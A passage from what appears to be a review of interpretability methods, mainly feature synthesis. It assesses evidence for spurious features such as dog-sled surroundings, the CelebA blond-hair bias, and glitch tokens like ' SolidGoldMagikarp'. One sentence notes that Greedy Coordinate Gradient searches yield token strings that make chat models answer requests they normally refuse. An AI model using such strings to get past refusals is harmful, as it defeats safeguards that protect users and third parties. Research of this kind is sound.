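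Another result is less impressive than it sounds. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. But testing ten patches on 50 photographs gives 500 attempts per pair. If each attempt succeeded independently 1.7% of the time, we would expect only about one pair in 5,000 to have no successes. A 1.7% success rate would not be surprising for classes the network already mixes up.

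### Spurious features in Salient ImageNet

More recently, DEXTER and LINE have tried to find such features by searching for prompts whose generated images activate a unit. Both used the Salient ImageNet dataset, in which annotators labelled the five most important neurons for each class in a network's second-to-last layer. A neuron is labelled *core* if it responds to the object and *spurious* if it responds to something that accompanies the object.

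Carnemolla and colleagues highlight the class "dog sled" in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Salient ImageNet labels all five neurons for this class as spurious because none of them responds to a sled, and DEXTER's pictures and descriptions matched those labels. The network may therefore recognise dog sleds mainly from their surroundings. A photograph of a sled in a garage would help test this, but the example doesn't include one.

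In the comparison on 30 classes, DEXTER's prompts activated the target class more often than class names, descriptions written by ChatGPT, or captions based on DiffExplainer. For classes with mainly spurious features, DEXTER's prompts activated the target class with 63 out of 100 pictures, compared with 41 for ChatGPT's descriptions and 33 for the DiffExplainer captions. For classes with mainly core features, DEXTER scored 88, ChatGPT 79 and DiffExplainer 48. These scores show that DEXTER finds prompts whose pictures activate the target class. They don't measure how many spurious features it identifies, or how often it calls a feature spurious when it isn't.

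Zaigrajew and colleagues applied LINE to the five main spurious features of the class "bathing cap". In tests of this kind, LINE's pictures activated the neurons more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's higher activations to visual artefacts that activate a neuron without explaining it.

One test of LINE's labels for neurons in a scene classifier used an image editor to remove the object named in the label from a real photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artefacts, so a small drop in activation doesn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong. The same test would suit spurious features well. If someone removed the fence from photographs of llamas, the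 change in the llama logit would show how much the network relies on the fence.

One DEXTER result on real photographs comes closer to confirming a natural fault. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. After ordinary training, a classifier for blond hair was right only 47.7% of the time on its worst group. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER to find words that activated each class, picked out the photographs that matched those words, and trained a new classifier that gave extra weight to the weakest groups. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91.3%. This shows that the words were useful, but researchers already knew about the bias, and CelebA is a standard test for methods that correct it.

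Another experiment compared DEXTER's written reports on age classifiers with reports that the same software produced from training photographs. The comparison included a gender bias that Carnemolla and colleagues had built in. The average similarity in meaning was 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. This suggests that someone without the data can learn much of what they would have learned from it, though two reports on the same classifier would be fairly similar anyway.

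### Glitch tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports a striking failure in language models, found during work on prompt synthesis but not through a synthesised prompt. The synthesis method adjusts a prompt's embeddings to make the model produce a chosen continuation, while keeping them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

To learn how the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J were arranged, researchers grouped tokens with similar embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same strange tokens kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

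When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 answered many of these requests evasively and some with insults, such as "You're a jerk" to "StreamerBot". To find more cases, they asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and then tried the suspicious ones on ChatGPT. This left 374 tokens, of which they classed 133 as "truly weird". The other 241 were often fragments of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

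The likely cause is a mismatch between the text developers use to choose a model's vocabulary and the text they train it on, which they may filter more heavily. A string that is common in the first text gets its own token, but if it is almost absent from the second, the model learns almost nothing about that token. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the post *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* traced several of the tokens to a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. The most active members had posted so often that their usernames became tokens. Comments that contain only a number would be obvious ones to filter out before training.

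A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), tested whether models could repeat the strange tokens, using ordinary English words and random strings of letters and digits as controls. Each prompt showed a model three examples of repeated strings and then a new string to repeat. GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 strange tokens, but all 100 words and all 100 random strings. The largest version of GPT-2 repeated 43 of the 85 tokens, 98 of the words and 94 of the random strings. The models could usually repeat a nonsense string made of familiar tokens, so unfamiliar text was not the problem.

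Some of these tokens also caused errors in GPT-4, a later model. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison noted that it read " davidjl", part of another counting enthusiast's username, as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". According to a later review in the LessWrong comments, newer versions have mostly or entirely lost the original behaviour.

Ordinary prompt synthesis would probably not have found these tokens. It searches for prompts that maximise a chosen output, and nobody would have thought to search for a prompt that makes a model say "distribute". Once someone suspects that such tokens exist, they can easily test every token in the vocabulary one by one, without synthesising prompts.

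### Failures that a search of the data would miss

Dataset search takes less compute than synthesis, so the most valuable cases are those it would miss. The table groups the findings into ten cases. The last column shows whether someone searching or browsing the training data would probably notice the feature.

| Case | Test on real inputs | Visible in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms with dumbbells | None reported | Yes |
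| Fences with llamas and zebras | None reported | Yes |
| Noodles with woks | Pasted noodles | Yes |
| Cats with cartons, children with tricycles | Pasted photographs | Yes |
| Surroundings of dog sleds and bathing caps | Annotated photographs | Yes, already labelled |
| Blond men in CelebA | Accuracy on photographs | Yes, already known |
| Baseball turns a whale into a shark | Pasted baseball | Not easily |
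| Traffic light turns a bee into a fly | Pasted traffic light | Not easily |
| Birds as killer whales, cars as crabs | Pasted photographs | Not easily |
| Glitch tokens | Requests to repeat them | Not easily |

Four of the ten cases are failures that would be hard to find from the data. The count depends on how one groups them, and SNAFUE alone could supply hundreds of rows. But two of the four provide little evidence about synthesis without a dataset, because the baseball came from an atlas built on a million training images and the glitch tokens came from a map of the vocabulary. The other two, the traffic light and the confusions that SNAFUE found, are both from Casper and colleagues, whose methods also needed ordinary photographs.

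Synthesis still has some value for the six cases that are visible in the data. An outside auditor may have a network but not its training data, and synthesis can suggest which of many accompanying objects the network has learned to use. The advantage is smaller for a developer who has the data, because they can look at the llama photographs in a few minutes and test a suspicion about fences with a handful of new ones.

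The table leaves out the strings of apparently random tokens that make chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. Searches like Greedy Coordinate Gradient produce many of these strings, which cause real failures and appear in no dataset. But unlike the cases in the table, they usually don't reveal a feature that a person could name and look for elsewhere.

### Why there are so few cases

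Casper and colleagues observed in 2023 that interpretability tools had found "comparatively few" previously unknown bugs. They attribute this partly to the tools' dependence on datasets. If that were the main reason, synthesis should have found many more by now, because it has existed since 2009 and feature-level attacks since 2021.

Other explanations seem at least as plausible. People may find most bugs without any special tool, by using a model and noticing that something is wrong. Confirming a suspected failure also takes work that many papers skip, as the dumbbell and llama examples show. Researchers also usually test new methods on problems where the answer is already known. DEXTER in 2025 and LINE in 2026 both relied on features that annotators had already labelled, so neither result is a clear counterexample to the observation. Developers may also find faults with these tools and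 fix them without publishing anything, in which case the published list would be incomplete.

Published cases are also hard to generalise from because researchers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a team synthesises pictures for 1,000 classes, sees something odd in 50 of them, and tests all 50, but only five cause mistakes on real photographs. If the paper shows the best three, a reader sees three successes and no failures. The paper could look the same if 45 of the 50 had caused mistakes. The published cases prove that synthesis can reveal a real fault, but they don't show how many searches find nothing or how many odd objects cause no mistakes.

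A few sources give some idea of the total. Three of the four natural-image attacks that Casper and colleagues describe from their 2021 work succeeded, though they may have tried others. The thesis lists 26 ImageNet classes, chosen for being common and easy to recognise, and points out suspicious objects in nine. None of the nine has a reported test, so we can't say how many are real faults. SNAFUE almost completely failed to find natural images that reliably make a network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, which is as informative as its successes.

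*Human-aligned Deep Learning* also reports a failed attempt to use synthesis to find out how a network could tell from a chest X-ray whether the patient was male or female. This ability is worrying if the images are supposed to be anonymous. When only the last layer was trained on X-rays, the network was right 79.8% of the time, and the synthesised pictures were hard to interpret. Training the whole network raised its accuracy to 95.8%, but the pictures became even harder to interpret.

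The thesis describes adding priors based on what X-rays look like, including left-right symmetry, a typical brightness range and the kind of noise found in X-rays. These generally didn't make the pictures clearer, and the pictures changed a lot with the search settings. Part of the difficulty is that a viewer needs medical training to notice that something in an X-ray doesn't belong there, whereas anyone can see that a fence is not part of a llama. The network had clearly learned to recognise something in the X-rays, but the synthesised pictures gave no usable clue to what it was.
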